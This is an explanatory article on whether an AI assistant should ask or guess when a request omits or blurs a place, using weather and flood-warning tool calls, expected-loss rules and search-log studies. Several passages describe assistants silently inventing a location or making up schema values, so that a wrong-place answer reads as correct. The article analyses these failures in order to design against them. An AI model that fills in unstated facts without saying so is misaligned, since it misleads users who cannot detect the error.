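# Clarifying questions versus guessing when a request to an AI assistant leaves out the place

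## What the assistant faces when the place is missing

The answers to many everyday requests to an AI assistant depend on a place, such as requests for tomorrow's weather, the income limit for a benefit, the local rules on burning garden waste, or the unemployment rate. People do not always say which place they mean, and sometimes they give a name that fits several. A request is an *underspecified location query* if its answer depends on a place that the user has not identified precisely enough for the software to look up the answer.

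An assistant's language model does not contain today's weather or current flood warnings. It gets them through a *tool call*, a structured request to outside software with named values filled in, and much of that software will not run without a place. If the user hasn't given one, the assistant can ask, which takes the user's time and may be unnecessary, or it can fill in a place itself, in which case the user may get a fluent answer about the wrong town.

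### One tool call from start to finish

Developers give a model a tool by describing it. Anthropic's *Define tools*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, uses a weather tool as the example. The description consists of a name (`get_weather`), a sentence on what the tool does, and a *schema*, which lists the two values (parameters) that the tool accepts. The first, `location`, is text, described as "The city and state, e.g. San Francisco, CA". It is a *required parameter*, which means the tool will not run without it. The second, `unit`, must be celsius or fahrenheit, and the model may leave it out.

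A user types "What's the weather in San Francisco?" The application sends the model this question along with the tool's description. Under the default setting, the model can either write an ordinary reply or call the tool. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude calls a tool when the request matches what the tool does and the answer is not already in the conversation. Here it calls the tool by outputting the name `get_weather` and the value `{"location": "San Francisco, CA"}`. The application, not the model, runs the lookup and sends back the result, in this example "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy". The model then uses the result to write the reply that the user sees. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documents the same sequence for its own models.

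Even in this easy case, the user wrote only "San Francisco" and the model added "CA". Nobody would object to that, but the same step adds a whole city when the model has less to go on. In Anthropic's own example, a user asks only "What's the weather?" and a Claude model might call the tool with "New York, NY" and fahrenheit. The choice of unit hardly matters, since 15 degrees Celsius and 59 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, but a user who is not in New York would get the weather for the wrong city.

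### Why an invented place passes the check

Making a parameter required does not stop the model from guessing its value. JSON Schema (2020), the specification behind these schemas, defines `required` to mean only that the parameter's name must appear in the record. A separate rule checks that the value is text. "New York, NY" passes both checks, as would "Paris" or an empty string, because the note about city and state is guidance for the model and the checking software does not enforce it. The software also never receives the user's message, so it cannot compare the value with what the user wrote.

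Stricter input rules improve the form of the value but don't stop the assistant from guessing the wrong place. The Model Context Protocol's *Quickstart*, a tutorial for a widely used standard that connects models to tools, builds an alerts tool that accepts only a two-letter state code. The rule checks only the length, so it accepts `ZZ` as well as `NY`. Replacing it with a list of real state codes would reject `ZZ` but still accept `NY` for a user in Ohio.

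Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes strict mode as a constraint on the model's output during generation, so that a call can only come out in a form that fits the schema. This prevents calls with a missing `location` but not calls with an invented one. In OpenAI's version, described in *Structured outputs*, the developer must mark every parameter as required, and the model returns a value for each. The same guide warns that a model may make up values to fit the schema when the user's input has nothing to do with it. The developer can work around this by permitting `null`, an explicit blank, as a value, which OpenAI shows for the temperature unit. A developer could do the same for the place, which would give the model a valid way to record that it has none, though the application would then need code to handle the blank.

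Without strict mode, a model can also leave the place out, so that the call fails. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, if the application returns an error about the missing `location`, Claude retries two or three times with the value filled in before apologizing to the user. The guide also notes that a missing parameter usually means the model lacked the information it needed. But the error goes to the model, not the user, so the second attempt can only be a guess unless the place was already in the conversation.

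A developer can also prevent clarifying questions without intending to. OpenAI and Anthropic both document a setting that forces the model to call a tool. With Anthropic's version, the model writes no ordinary text before the call, even if instructed to, so it cannot ask the user a question first. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, do not support the setting.

### Three kinds of gap

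The plainest gap is a *missing place*. "What's the weather?" names no place at all, and nothing in the words narrows it down.

An *ambiguous place name* is a name that several places share. About thirty US states, for example, have a Washington County. A user who writes "Washington County" may well think the name is complete, since people who live there have little reason to add the state in conversation. But someone has to settle on a state before the assistant can request flood warnings by county. The US National Weather Service's *NWS Watch, Warning, and Advisory Geolocation* explains that the service ties flood warnings to counties, and that each county's code consists of its state's two-letter abbreviation, a C for county, and a number. Washington County is NYC115 in New York and ORC067 in Oregon.

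In a *level mismatch*, the user names one kind of place and the tool needs another. Suppose the tool takes a county and the user asks about New York City. The name is clear, but the city covers five counties. The forecast tool in the Model Context Protocol tutorial takes a latitude and a longitude, and the tutorial suggests trying it with "What's the weather in Sacramento?" It includes no tool for turning names into coordinates, so the model has to produce them from what it learned in training. That is probably fine for a city but less reliable for a county, because the National Weather Service forecasts on a grid of squares about 2.5 kilometers wide, and Washington County, New York, covers roughly 350 of them.

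A mismatch can also make it look as if there are no warnings when there are. The National Weather Service issues alerts for snowstorms, heat and other large events by forecast zone, which can cross county lines, but it issues others, including flood warnings, by county. It cautions that a request for alerts by forecast zone does not return the county alerts. A tool that converts the user's town into its forecast zone could therefore get back an empty list while a flood warning covers the town. A request by coordinates avoids this because it returns the active alerts for that point, whether the service issued them by zone or by county.

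One request can contain several gaps. If a tool requires a state code and the user says "Washington County", the name is ambiguous, and it refers to a county rather than a state. A careless assistant might fill in `WA`, which passes the two-letter check even though the state of Washington has no Washington County.

Two kinds of request resemble these but need different treatment. Someone who asks for a week in February "anywhere warm" has left the place open on purpose. The assistant's job is to choose one, so it shouldn't ask which place the user means, though a question about budget might still be useful. In an underspecified query, the user already has a place in mind that would make one answer right and another wrong. Other questions have answers that don't depend on place, such as how a flood watch differs from a flood warning in the United States, so the assistant doesn't need a location.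 Some questions are harder to classify. "What's the minimum wage?" sounds like a general question, and the federal rate could be a correct answer for an American user, but many states set a higher rate, and a worker in one of them probably wants that figure.

### What the assistant can do about it

Suppose a user who lives in Washington County, New York, asks an assistant, "Are there flood warnings in Washington County?" A flood warning is in force there and in no other Washington County. The assistant has the user's words and, in some products, a little information about the user.

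| Response | What the assistant does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Asks before it looks anything up | "Which state is your Washington County in?" |
| Silent guess | Picks Oregon, looks it up, does not mention the choice | "No, there are no flood warnings in Washington County right now." |
| Stated assumption | Picks Oregon, looks it up, says so | "There are no flood warnings in Washington County, Oregon. If you meant another state, tell me which." |
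| Context location | Takes New York from the user's phone | "Yes, a flood warning is in force for Washington County, New York." |
| Wider answer | Checks every Washington County | "Only the Washington County in New York has a flood warning right now." |
| Gazetteer lookup | Finds the places that share the name, then chooses one of the responses above | Nothing yet |

The *silent guess* does the most damage here, and the user cannot notice it. The reply is true of Oregon and repeats the user's own words, so it reads as an answer to the question. A guess about a missing place is often easier to catch. If the assistant answers "What's the weather?" with "It's 15 degrees in New York", a user in Ohio will see the mistake. That is still a silent guess, since the assistant did not say that it had chosen the city, but the user can see which city it used. When the name is ambiguous, the user also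 needs to see the state, which a reply can easily omit.

A *stated assumption* can rest on the same bad guess, but the user can correct it with one more message if they read past "There are no flood warnings" to the state the assistant assumed. The assistant needs no extra information to name the state, because it filled in the state itself.

A *clarifying question* usually comes from the model, which writes it in place of a tool call, but it can also come from the tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* describes how a tool can pause a call, have the application show the user a short form, and resume the call with the answer. An alerts tool built this way could accept "Washington County", find about thirty matches, and offer a list of states. Whether the user is asked then depends more on a rule the programmer wrote than on the model's judgment. The programmer must also decide what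 the tool does without an answer, because the user can decline or dismiss the form and some applications cannot show one.

*Context location* means a place taken from the device, the account, stored memory or the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, for example, has an optional field where the developer can enter the user's approximate city, region, country and time zone. In the running example, context location gives the right answer with no effort from the user. It can give the wrong answer when people ask about somewhere else. A user in Albany whose mother lives in Washington County, Pennsylvania, would get an answer about New York. Context may also not show which county the user means. A phone in Boston is in a state with no Washington County but near several states that have one. If the reply names the state, as the table's version does, the user can at least see such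 an error.

A *wider answer* covers several candidate places or a larger area. The National Weather Service accepts a request for all active alerts in a state, so if the assistant knows the state but not the county, it can return the statewide list. For "Washington County", it would have to check each of the thirty or so counties with that name. If none of them has a flood warning, the assistant can answer fully by saying so, without learning which county the user meant. If eight have warnings, the user has to search through a list. A wider answer is little help for "What's the weather?", since hardly anyone wants a summary for the whole country.

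The last row of the table is a preparatory step. A *gazetteer* is a database of place names with their coordinates and administrative areas. The National Weather Service refers developers to a Census Bureau list of state and county codes, which would be enough for this request. If the user had asked about Multnomah County, the lookup would have returned only one county, in Oregon, and the assistant wouldn't have needed to ask. For Washington County, it returns every county with that name, so the assistant can ask "Which state?" instead of the vaguer "Where are you?" The assistant can also combine the list with other information, such as the phone's location. If the phone is in Fort Edward, New York, only one of the candidate counties contains it, so the assistant can report the warning, name the county and state, and mention that it used the phone's location.

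## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

A clarifying question takes a little of the user's time even when it wasn't needed, while a guess causes a loss only if it is wrong, though that loss may be large. Decision theory lets us compare the two on one scale, and the calculation is short when the place is missing or ambiguous.

### Ask or guess

Let p be the probability that the assistant's best guess at the place is right, L the cost to the user of an answer about the wrong place, and c the cost of a question that settles the matter. A guess is wrong with probability 1 − p, so guessing costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c every time. The assistant should therefore ask when

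c < (1 − p)L

Equivalently, the assistant should guess only when p is above 1 − c/L. Take the bother of one short question as the unit, so that c = 1. If a wrong place is twice as much bother (L = 2), as it might be for someone deciding whether to take a jacket, the guess only has to be more likely right than wrong. It has to be more than 90 percent likely to be right at L = 10, and more than 99 percent at L = 100. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the examples that follow.

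The rule is a simple case of one that Horvitz developed for LookOut in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut was a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The expected value of each response is a straight line when plotted against that probability, and the best response is the one with the highest line. Asking is best in the middle range because a question annoys the user less than an unwanted appointment but helps less than a wanted one. The range has two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. Only the upper one matters for a location query, because the user has already asked for something.

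The thresholds depend on the user's situation. In Horvitz's account, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. Someone running for a train might prefer a forecast for the most likely place to a question, which means a higher c in the notation here.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats clarification as a special case of the value-of-information problem, which it traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In this framework, information is worth gathering if its benefit to the decision outweighs the burden of gathering it.

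Later authors count losses differently. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a table of losses for a robot that takes spoken-style instructions. Executing an ambiguous instruction has a loss of 5, and asking about a clear one has a loss of 1. If every instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute one only when the probability that it is clear is above 5/6. The rule above, with L = 5 and c = 1, gives a threshold of 4/5. The thresholds differ because Derner counts a loss for a question only when it was needless. That is defensible, since a user who left out the state may not mind being asked for it, but they still have to read the question and type an answer.

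In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) let the system ask about a fixed percentage of requests instead of assigning a penalty c to each question. The system's score depends on whether it picks the requests where clarification improves the answer most. Zhang and Choi would allow more questions where stakes are high and fewer where time is short. The limit still implies a value for c. If questions are ranked by how much they improve the answer, c is the gain from the last one that fits within the limit.

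Zhang and Choi also point out that a name several places share can still have a p close to 1, since "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia. They add that a question helps only if the assistant can use the answer. If the alerts tool has no data for any of the candidate counties, asking which one the user meant won't help.

### Adding a stated assumption

So far a wrong guess has always cost L, which fits a guess that the assistant doesn't state and the user doesn't catch. If the assistant names the place it assumed, the user may notice the error. Suppose they notice with probability d and correct it at cost r, by typing "No, New York" and reading a second answer. A wrong guess then costs dr + (1 − d)L on average, and the expected cost of answering with a stated assumption is (1 − p)(dr + (1 − d)L).

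Let p = 0.8, c = 1, d = 0.9 and r = 1.5, so a correction is somewhat more trouble than answering a question.

| Response | Expected cost | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | (1 − p)L | 2 | 20 |
| Clarifying question | c | 1 | 1 |
| Stated assumption | (1 − p)(dr + (1 − d)L) | 0.47 | 2.27 |

At L = 10, stating an assumption is better than asking, and asking is better than guessing silently. With a stated assumption, four in five users get the right answer straight away, and most of the rest correct the error at a loss of 1.5 each. At L = 100, asking is best, because with a stated assumption 2 percent of users get an answer for the wrong place and do not notice. They account for 2 of the stated assumption's expected loss of 2.27. With the other numbers fixed, asking and stating an assumption have the same expected loss at L = 36.5.

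The result depends heavily on d, the share of errors that users notice. At L = 10, stating an assumption is better than asking as long as users notice at least 59 percent of errors. At L = 100, they would have to notice more than 96 percent.

Asking is better than guessing when the guess is unlikely enough to be right, even if users notice every error. With d = 1, the cost of the stated assumption is (1 − p)r, which is more than c once p falls below one third. A request about "Washington County" is such a case when nothing favors any of the thirty or so candidates, since almost every user would have to correct the reply.

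*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to this extension. Its method compares the value of asking with the value of acting. When the user can reply to an answer, the value of acting includes what the assistant would learn from a correction, and acting first is often better. To save computation, the method sets the chance of a correction equal to the chance that the assistant's top interpretation is wrong, which amounts to d = 1. That value is reasonable when the user can tell that the answer is wrong, but too high when the answer is about the wrong Washington County, because the user could easily mistake it for the right one.

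Designers of telephone voice systems, who met the same problem years ago, call a stated assumption *implicit confirmation*. The system repeats what it understood and carries on. Nuance's developer guide, *Requesting confirmation*, warns that users may not notice a misunderstanding, or may be unsure how to correct it or reluctant to try. It recommends implicit confirmation when confidence is high and an error would do little harm, the same conditions that favor it in the table. Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, in *Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006), cite earlier findings that users become confused about how to respond when a system presents wrong information as correct. Because text stays on the screen, d is probably higher for a typed assistant than for a voice system, but neither source gives a value that could be used here.

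A designer can also reduce r. One of Horvitz's principles is to minimize the cost of poor guesses, for instance by giving the user an easy way to reject them. If a reply names Oregon and lists the other states beneath it, the user can correct the guess with one tap. If that reduces r to 0.5, the stated assumption costs 0.29 at L = 10 but still 2.09 at L = 100, because easier correction doesn't help users who never notice the mistake.

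### Which question to ask

Once asking looks worthwhile, the assistant still has to choose a question. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) describes a model trained to rank clarification questions on technical help forums. Its criterion, borrowed from decision theory, is that a good question is one whose expected answer will be useful. The standard measure is the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI), the expected loss from the best guess now minus the expected loss once the uncertainty is gone.

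Suppose a user asks about flood warnings in Washington County, and the earlier conversation leaves three candidates: Oregon with probability 0.5, New York with 0.3 and Pennsylvania with 0.2. Let the loss from a wrong guess be L = 10. The best guess is Oregon, which is wrong half the time, so its expected loss is 5. If the assistant knew the county, the loss would be zero. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 5, and no question about the place can be worth more than that.

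"Which state?" distinguishes all three candidates, so it is worth the full 5. A yes-or-no question is worth less. The answer to "Do you mean the one in Oregon?" is yes half the time. After a no, New York has probability 0.6 and Pennsylvania 0.4, so the assistant guesses New York and is wrong 40 percent of the time. The expected loss falls from 5 to 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2, which makes the question worth 3. "Do you mean the one in New York?" is also worth 3, since after a no the assistant guesses Oregon and is wrong only if the user meant Pennsylvania. Asking about Pennsylvania is worth 2. These yes-or-no questions take about as much effort to answer as "Which state?", so the assistant has little reason to ask them.

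*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. For each possible question, the assistant takes the expected value of the best action after the answer, then subtracts the value of the best action now and the cost of asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is above zero. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, before the cost of asking is subtracted, a question can't have negative value for an assistant with accurate probabilities, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and keep its original guess. That value is zero when no possible answer would improve on the guess.

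"What is your ZIP code?" would also separate the three counties, so it too is worth 5 before costs. But it takes more effort and asks for more personal information. Dong and colleagues note that clarifying questions can draw out sensitive details and recommend collecting as little as possible. If the ZIP code question costs 2 and "Which state?" costs 1, their net values are 3 and 4, so the state question is better. Like the phone's location, the user's ZIP code may also not match the place they are asking about.

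The ZIP code question becomes the better choice when the state doesn't identify the county. Suppose the user wrote "my county" and the candidates are Albany County in New York, with probability 0.5, and Multnomah County and Washington County, both in Oregon, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. "Which state?" doesn't distinguish the two Oregon counties, so it is worth 3, or 2 after its cost. The ZIP code question is still worth close to 5, or about 3 after its cost. It falls slightly short of 5 because some ZIP codes cross county lines. For a less serious request, with L below 5, the state question is better again because a wrong guess between the Oregon counties does less harm.

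These values depend on the starting probabilities, so choosing those probabilities for convenience can distort the values. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* lists several recent systems built on this theory. One of them, described in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), applies EVPI to the parameters of a tool call. If a parameter has a finite list of possible values and the user has given none, the method treats every value as equally likely. Each of thirty matching counties would then start at p = 1/30, even if the conversation made one of them much more likely, and "Boston" would be as likely to mean the one in Georgia as the one in Massachusetts. The formula also assigns the same loss to every wrong call, whether the result is a wrong forecast or a missed flood warning.

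### Why entropy alone is not enough

Many systems ignore the costs and ask whenever they are uncertain enough. They usually measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is the sum of each candidate's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. The result, in bits, is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three candidates. A system with an *entropy threshold* asks as long as the entropy is above a chosen number.

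The same idea can rank questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's expected information gain as the average drop in entropy from its answer. By that measure, "Do you mean the one in Oregon?" has an expected gain of 1 bit and "Do you mean the one in New York?" 0.88 bits, although the two questions are worth the same to the user.

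Entropy measures how uncertain the assistant is about which place the user means, but not how much a wrong guess matters. A user who asks for the weather in Washington County and one who asks about flood warnings there may leave the assistant with the same probabilities, and therefore the same entropy. Suppose two counties are equally likely, and the loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 100 for a wrong flood report. The expected loss from guessing is then 0.5 for the forecast and 50 for the flood report. If the loss from asking a question is between these, the assistant should guess in the first case and ask in the second, so no single entropy threshold is right for both.

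Dong and colleagues show the effect with two guessing tasks. Each question subtracts 0.05 from the score in both, but a correct guess at an animal adds 1 and a correct medical diagnosis adds 10. In their example, a rule that stops at 90 percent confidence kept asking about the animal until question 17, though the model had settled on the right one by question 8. The same rule stopped at question 9 in the medical task, with the wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information rule stopped earlier than the 90 percent rule on the animal and later on the diagnosis. This is one hand-picked example, but the theory predicts the pattern.

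Entropy can be a poor guide to when to ask, even when the stakes are equal. Suppose one county has probability 0.8 and twenty others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 1.59 bits, higher than for the three counties above, because the small probabilities add up. But the best guess is wrong only 20 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the three counties. An assistant that asks only when entropy exceeds 1.5 bits would therefore ask in the safer case and guess in the riskier one. This could realistically happen with place names, because a well-known place often shares its name with many small ones.

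A threshold on p itself avoids that second fault, but it has to change with L, as the first rule showed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that a system that maximizes information gain implicitly assumes that asking questions does not burden the user and that the user's reward is the logarithm of the probability the assistant assigns to the true meaning. Someone asking about a flood is not rewarded that way. Entropy remains a usable shortcut for an assistant that does a single job, where L hardly varies, but L varies more for a general assistant that handles both forecasts and flood warnings.

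### When the premises fail

A question often won't settle the matter, though the basic rule assumes it will. The user may not know which county they live in, or may answer "near the river." *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) includes this possibility in its formula for a robot that has failed at a task and can ask a person why. In the paper's simulation, the person's answer is right 80 percent of the time, useless 15 percent and wrong 5 percent.

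In the earlier example, with p = 0.8 and L = 10, the assistant falls back on its guess after a useless answer from the user, at an expected cost of 2, and a wrong answer costs 10. With those rates, asking costs 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.8, slightly less than the 2 for guessing silently. At L = 100, asking costs 9, about four times as much as answering with a stated assumption. The case for asking when stakes are high therefore depends on users being able to answer.

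The assistant can recover most of this loss by also naming the place in its reply after asking. If users still notice 90 percent of errors, asking at L = 100 comes down to 1.91, which is again better than the stated assumption, though only slightly. The 90 percent figure is optimistic for people who gave the wrong county because they don't know their own. It is better to ask them something they can answer, such as the name of their town, which the assistant can convert to a county with a gazetteer.

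Answers and corrections need checking as well. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), a study of simulated household agents, treats a user's correction as a claim that may be false and has the agent choose between checking the world and going back to the speaker. If a user replies "Massachusetts," the assistant can check a gazetteer and find that the state has no Washington County. The wording of an answer also matters. When Pathak and Krishna rephrased the person's answers in everyday language, two of the four models they tested did much worse, and one dropped from 79 percent correct to 54. A user who says "the one over by Vermont" probably means the county in New York, but Vermont also has a Washington County, and an assistant that just matches the state's name will pick that one.

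Some users will leave instead of replying to the question. If 5 percent do, and each loses 10 by leaving without an answer, the average loss from asking rises from 1 to 1.5. The assistant can avoid part of this loss by giving a provisional answer along with the question.

The assistant may also have a source that costs less to consult than the user. Pathak and Krishna let the robot use its own force sensors at a cost of 0.5, against 3 for asking a person. When they raised the cost of a question to 6 or more, the sensors became the best choice for four of the six models; the other two could not make good use of the readings. The assistant's equivalent is context location. If a lookup costs 0.1 and raises p from 0.8 to 0.95, then a lookup followed by a silent guess at L = 10 costs 0.6 in total, less than a question. But an operator would have to measure that improvement against the places users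 mean, because the phone's location is only a clue to them.

Looking up every candidate first can also make the question unnecessary. If none of the three Washington Counties has a flood warning, asking "Which state?" is worth nothing, even though the answer would still remove 1.49 bits of uncertainty about which county the user means.

Using a single L for every error is another simplification, and it matters if the lookups show a warning only in New York. Say a false all-clear carries a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 5. Answering for Oregon, the most likely county, has a 0.3 probability of giving a false all-clear, so the expected loss is 30. Answering for New York has a 0.7 probability of giving a false alarm, so the expected loss is only 3.5, which makes New York the better guess even though it is less likely. Reporting all three counties in one sentence is better still. This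 follows another of Horvitz's principles, to do less but do it correctly when uncertain. LookOut, for example, showed the whole week when it could not determine which day an email referred to.

Many systems get p by asking the model how confident it is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) points out that a single confidence score mixes two sources of uncertainty, a hard task and an incomplete request, and that only the second calls for a question. Matsnev has the model report them separately and triggers a question when the second passes a threshold. The separation helps, but both scores are still the model's own estimates, and Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident. If a model reports p as 0.95 when the true value is 0.8, then at L = 10 it will guess without asking, at an expected cost of 2, when a question would have cost 1.

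In Pathak and Krishna's tests, one model gave its confidence as 50 on every failed grasp and another gave 100. These were small open models diagnosing robot failures from camera images, so the result may not hold for a leading assistant asked about counties. Still, it shows that a stated confidence can carry no information. Telling the model the penalties doesn't reliably fix this either. Derner cites studies in which stated penalties barely changed how often models held back, or changed it in the right direction but not by enough, and adds that a correction fitted to one kind of task tends to work less well on another. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring how often the model is right and using that rate in place of its confidence. This seems feasible for places, because an operator could check a sample of past requests and count how often the model guessed the place the user meant.

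The extension to stated assumptions holds only if the user can repair the error. A user who gets the wrong forecast can ask for another, but one whose benefit application went to the wrong county office may have missed a deadline by the time they read the confirmation. In that case d no longer matters, a stated assumption is no better than a silent guess, and the original inequality applies. Nuance advises requiring an explicit yes or no before any action that the application cannot undo. The assistant can still state its assumption, but it has to do so before acting and then wait for a reply, which amounts to asking a question and incurs c.

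## Studies of users: how often they omit the place, and how they take being asked

The decision rules depend on how much a question burdens the user, which they take as given, and they leave open how often users omit the place. Most of the figures on missing places come from search engine logs, since search engines have had the same problem for more than twenty years. Those figures are old and describe searches rather than requests to an assistant. There is less evidence on how much a question bothers people, and most of it concerns details other than places.

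### Place names in search queries

In an early study, *Analyzing geographic queries*, Sanderson and Kohler (2004) read 2,500 different queries drawn at random from a 2001 log of about a million queries to the search engine Excite. They found a geographic term in 18.6 percent and a place name in 14.8 percent. They defined geographic terms broadly, including ZIP codes, words such as "county" and "street", compass directions, and adjectives such as "American" and "international".

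These percentages are based only on the words people typed, so they can't show how often people omit the place. For example, the method can't detect that someone who types "pizza" wants a restaurant nearby. Sanderson and Kohler also noticed that people sometimes add a region to a place name, especially when several places share the name, but they give no figure for this.

Gan, Attenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of Geographic Queries in a Search Engine Log*, took a random sample of 6,000 queries from three months of AOL searches in early 2006, typed by roughly 650,000 users. They removed web addresses and some garbled entries, then sorted the remaining 4,495 queries by hand. For each query, they judged separately whether the user wanted something in a particular US location and whether the query contained the name of a US city, county or state. Where the wording left the intent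 unclear, they looked at which result the user had clicked.

| Share of all 4,495 queries | Names a city, county or state | Names none |
|---|---|---|
| User wants something in a particular place | 12.01% | 0.93% |
| User does not | 24.44% | 62.62% |

Two thirds of the queries that contained a place name, including searches for Whitney Houston and Kentucky Fried Chicken, were not about that place. In the first row, about 42 of the 582 queries about a particular place did not name one, an omission rate of 7 percent. Some of those 42 users had probably still made the place clear, since landmarks and streets did not count as place names, and "Statue of Liberty" leaves little doubt about the city.

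But Gan and colleagues think they missed many searches that depended on a place, and most of those they describe lack a place name. A person who types the name of a chain store may want the nearest branch or the online shop, and the team did not try to guess which. The sample also included about 25 searches for map services such as MapQuest, whose users were presumably about to type a place on the next page. Adding those 25 alone raises the omission rate to 11 percent (67 of 607). The team classed 0.5 percent of one-word queries as geographic, compared with 31 percent of five-word queries, and they warn that a reader may not recognize the intent behind a very short query.

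People now ask assistants about some of the same subjects as these searches. The team found queries about hotels and real estate, as well as many about the weather and local government, including zoning laws and taxes.

### Queries that need a place but name none

In *Automatically identifying localizable queries* (2008), Welch and Cho describe software that identifies "localizable" queries with 94 percent accuracy. Welch's slides for a 2010 talk, *Addressing the Challenges of Underspecification in Web Search*, define these as queries for which the user's location, such as their city, is relevant. Welch estimates that about 16 percent of all queries depend on location only implicitly.

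The figure closest to an omission rate also comes from that work. *Discovering Users' Specific Geo Intent in Web Search* (Yi, Raghavan and Leggetter, 2009) cites it for the finding that when users expected results from a limited area, only about half of their queries named a location. The slides for the talk, *Discover Users' Specific Geo Intent in Web Search* (2009), add that about 30 percent of all queries may depend on a place, and about half of those name it.

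Sixteen percent of all queries is about 17 times the 0.93 percent that Gan and colleagues found. The logs differ, but the labeling rule probably explains more of the gap. Gan and colleagues counted a query in the AOL log only if they could tell that the user wanted something local, so they probably left out many people who had a place in mind. Welch's definition requires only that the location would be relevant, so the 16 percent probably includes people who had no place in mind, such as those who type "pizza" because they want a recipe.

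If its users behaved like these searchers, an assistant that asks whenever the place is missing would ask on about one request in six at the higher figure and about one in a hundred at the lower. For someone who makes twenty requests a day, that is about three times a day or once every five days.

The share of queries that name a place also depends on how a named place is defined. In 1.44 billion Yahoo queries from May 2008, the software that Yi and colleagues used found an explicit place in only 6.7 percent, less than half of Sanderson and Kohler's share. It looked only for US cities and accepted only matches above a confidence threshold. Combining that 6.7 percent with Welch's 16 percent would give an omission rate of 70 percent, mostly because the two figures measure different things.

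Even users who name a place may not name the kind of place the tool requires. In a breakdown that Yi and colleagues show in their slides, 84 percent of queries with a place gave a city, 13 percent a country and 3 percent a state. Gan and colleagues note that city residents tend to name their city rather than their county, which may mean little to them. A tool that takes a county will therefore probably be given some other kind of place most of the time. This is less of a problem for a tool that takes a state, since a well-known city is often enough to identify the state.

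### Requests to assistants

The figures for assistants are recent, but they are further from the question. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Ask*, wanted to know what goes wrong in requests to models that use tools. They showed ten volunteers 100 tools, in categories from sports to finance, and asked them to write a request for each one, 1,000 in all. Then they picked out the faulty requests and sorted them:

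| Fault | Share of faulty requests |
|---|---|
| Lacks a key detail | 56.0% |
| Contains an error, such as a mistyped account name | 17.3% |
| Asks for something the tools cannot do | 15.3% |
| Could refer to several things | 11.3% |

The 56 percent is a share of only the faulty requests. If there were 150 of these, split 84, 26, 23 and 17, the percentages would fit exactly, and about 8 percent of all 1,000 requests would have lacked a key detail. Larger totals would fit too, so this is only a reconstruction.

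A missing place belongs in the first category and an ambiguous place name in the last, but both categories cover much more than places. The paper's example of a missing detail is an alarm with no time, and its example of an ambiguous reference is a title shared by more than one film. The paper treats ambiguous references as harder to detect than missing details, which fits the case of Washington County.

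Wang and colleagues call these real-world instructions, but the volunteers wrote them on request. They could see which tool each request was for, which ordinary users usually can't, and that should have made omissions rarer. They were also inventing needs, which could have raised or lowered the rate of omissions. Someone who really wants to know whether to take an umbrella has a town in mind, but a volunteer inventing the question may not.

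In *HammerBench*, a test of mobile assistants, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that 76 percent of the queries in anonymized logs from real users had fewer than ten tokens (words or parts of words). Short requests leave less room for a place, but length alone doesn't show that something is missing, since "Flood warnings in Albany County, New York" is only seven words.

A language model wrote the incomplete requests in the HammerBench test, so they do not come straight from those logs. The model chose the details it judged most common in daily use and included only those. After checks by software and people, the team had 3,240 incomplete requests of realistic length. This number does not measure how often real users leave a detail out, and the model largely chose what to omit.

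Queries with the place name deleted may not resemble queries that people write without one. Yi and colleagues trained software to recognize place-dependent queries by taking queries that named a place and deleting the name. With one set of features, the software recognized 83 to 87 percent of the place-dependent queries in a test built the same way. It recognized only 36 to 41 percent in a second test, which could also include queries that had never named a place. Part of the drop may come from noisier labels, since the second test relied on which website the user had clicked. But people who leave out the place may also phrase the rest of the request differently.

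Another experiment suggests that people omit details even when they have a complete instruction to work from. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study that hired people to reproduce full instructions through a chat window. They conveyed every detail 34 percent of the time. The missing details could have been of any kind, not just the place, and an instruction with many parts gives people more chances to leave one out.

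None of these numbers is a direct count of omitted states or counties. They also can't be averaged, because one is a share of faulty requests, another is a share of attempts to pass on an instruction, and the search figures are shares of all queries or of place-dependent ones. An operator could make the direct count from its own records by sampling calls to a weather or benefits tool and checking whether the place in each call appears anywhere in what the user wrote.

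### Why people leave the place out

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that omissions are not random, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. It presents this as a reason to expect that specifying tasks will stay hard, not as a measured result. The argument applies well to places. A resident of Fort Edward who asks a neighbor whether they can burn leaves this week has no reason to mention New York, because the neighbor lives there too. An assistant lacks that shared background, and the resident may not notice the difference when typing the same question.

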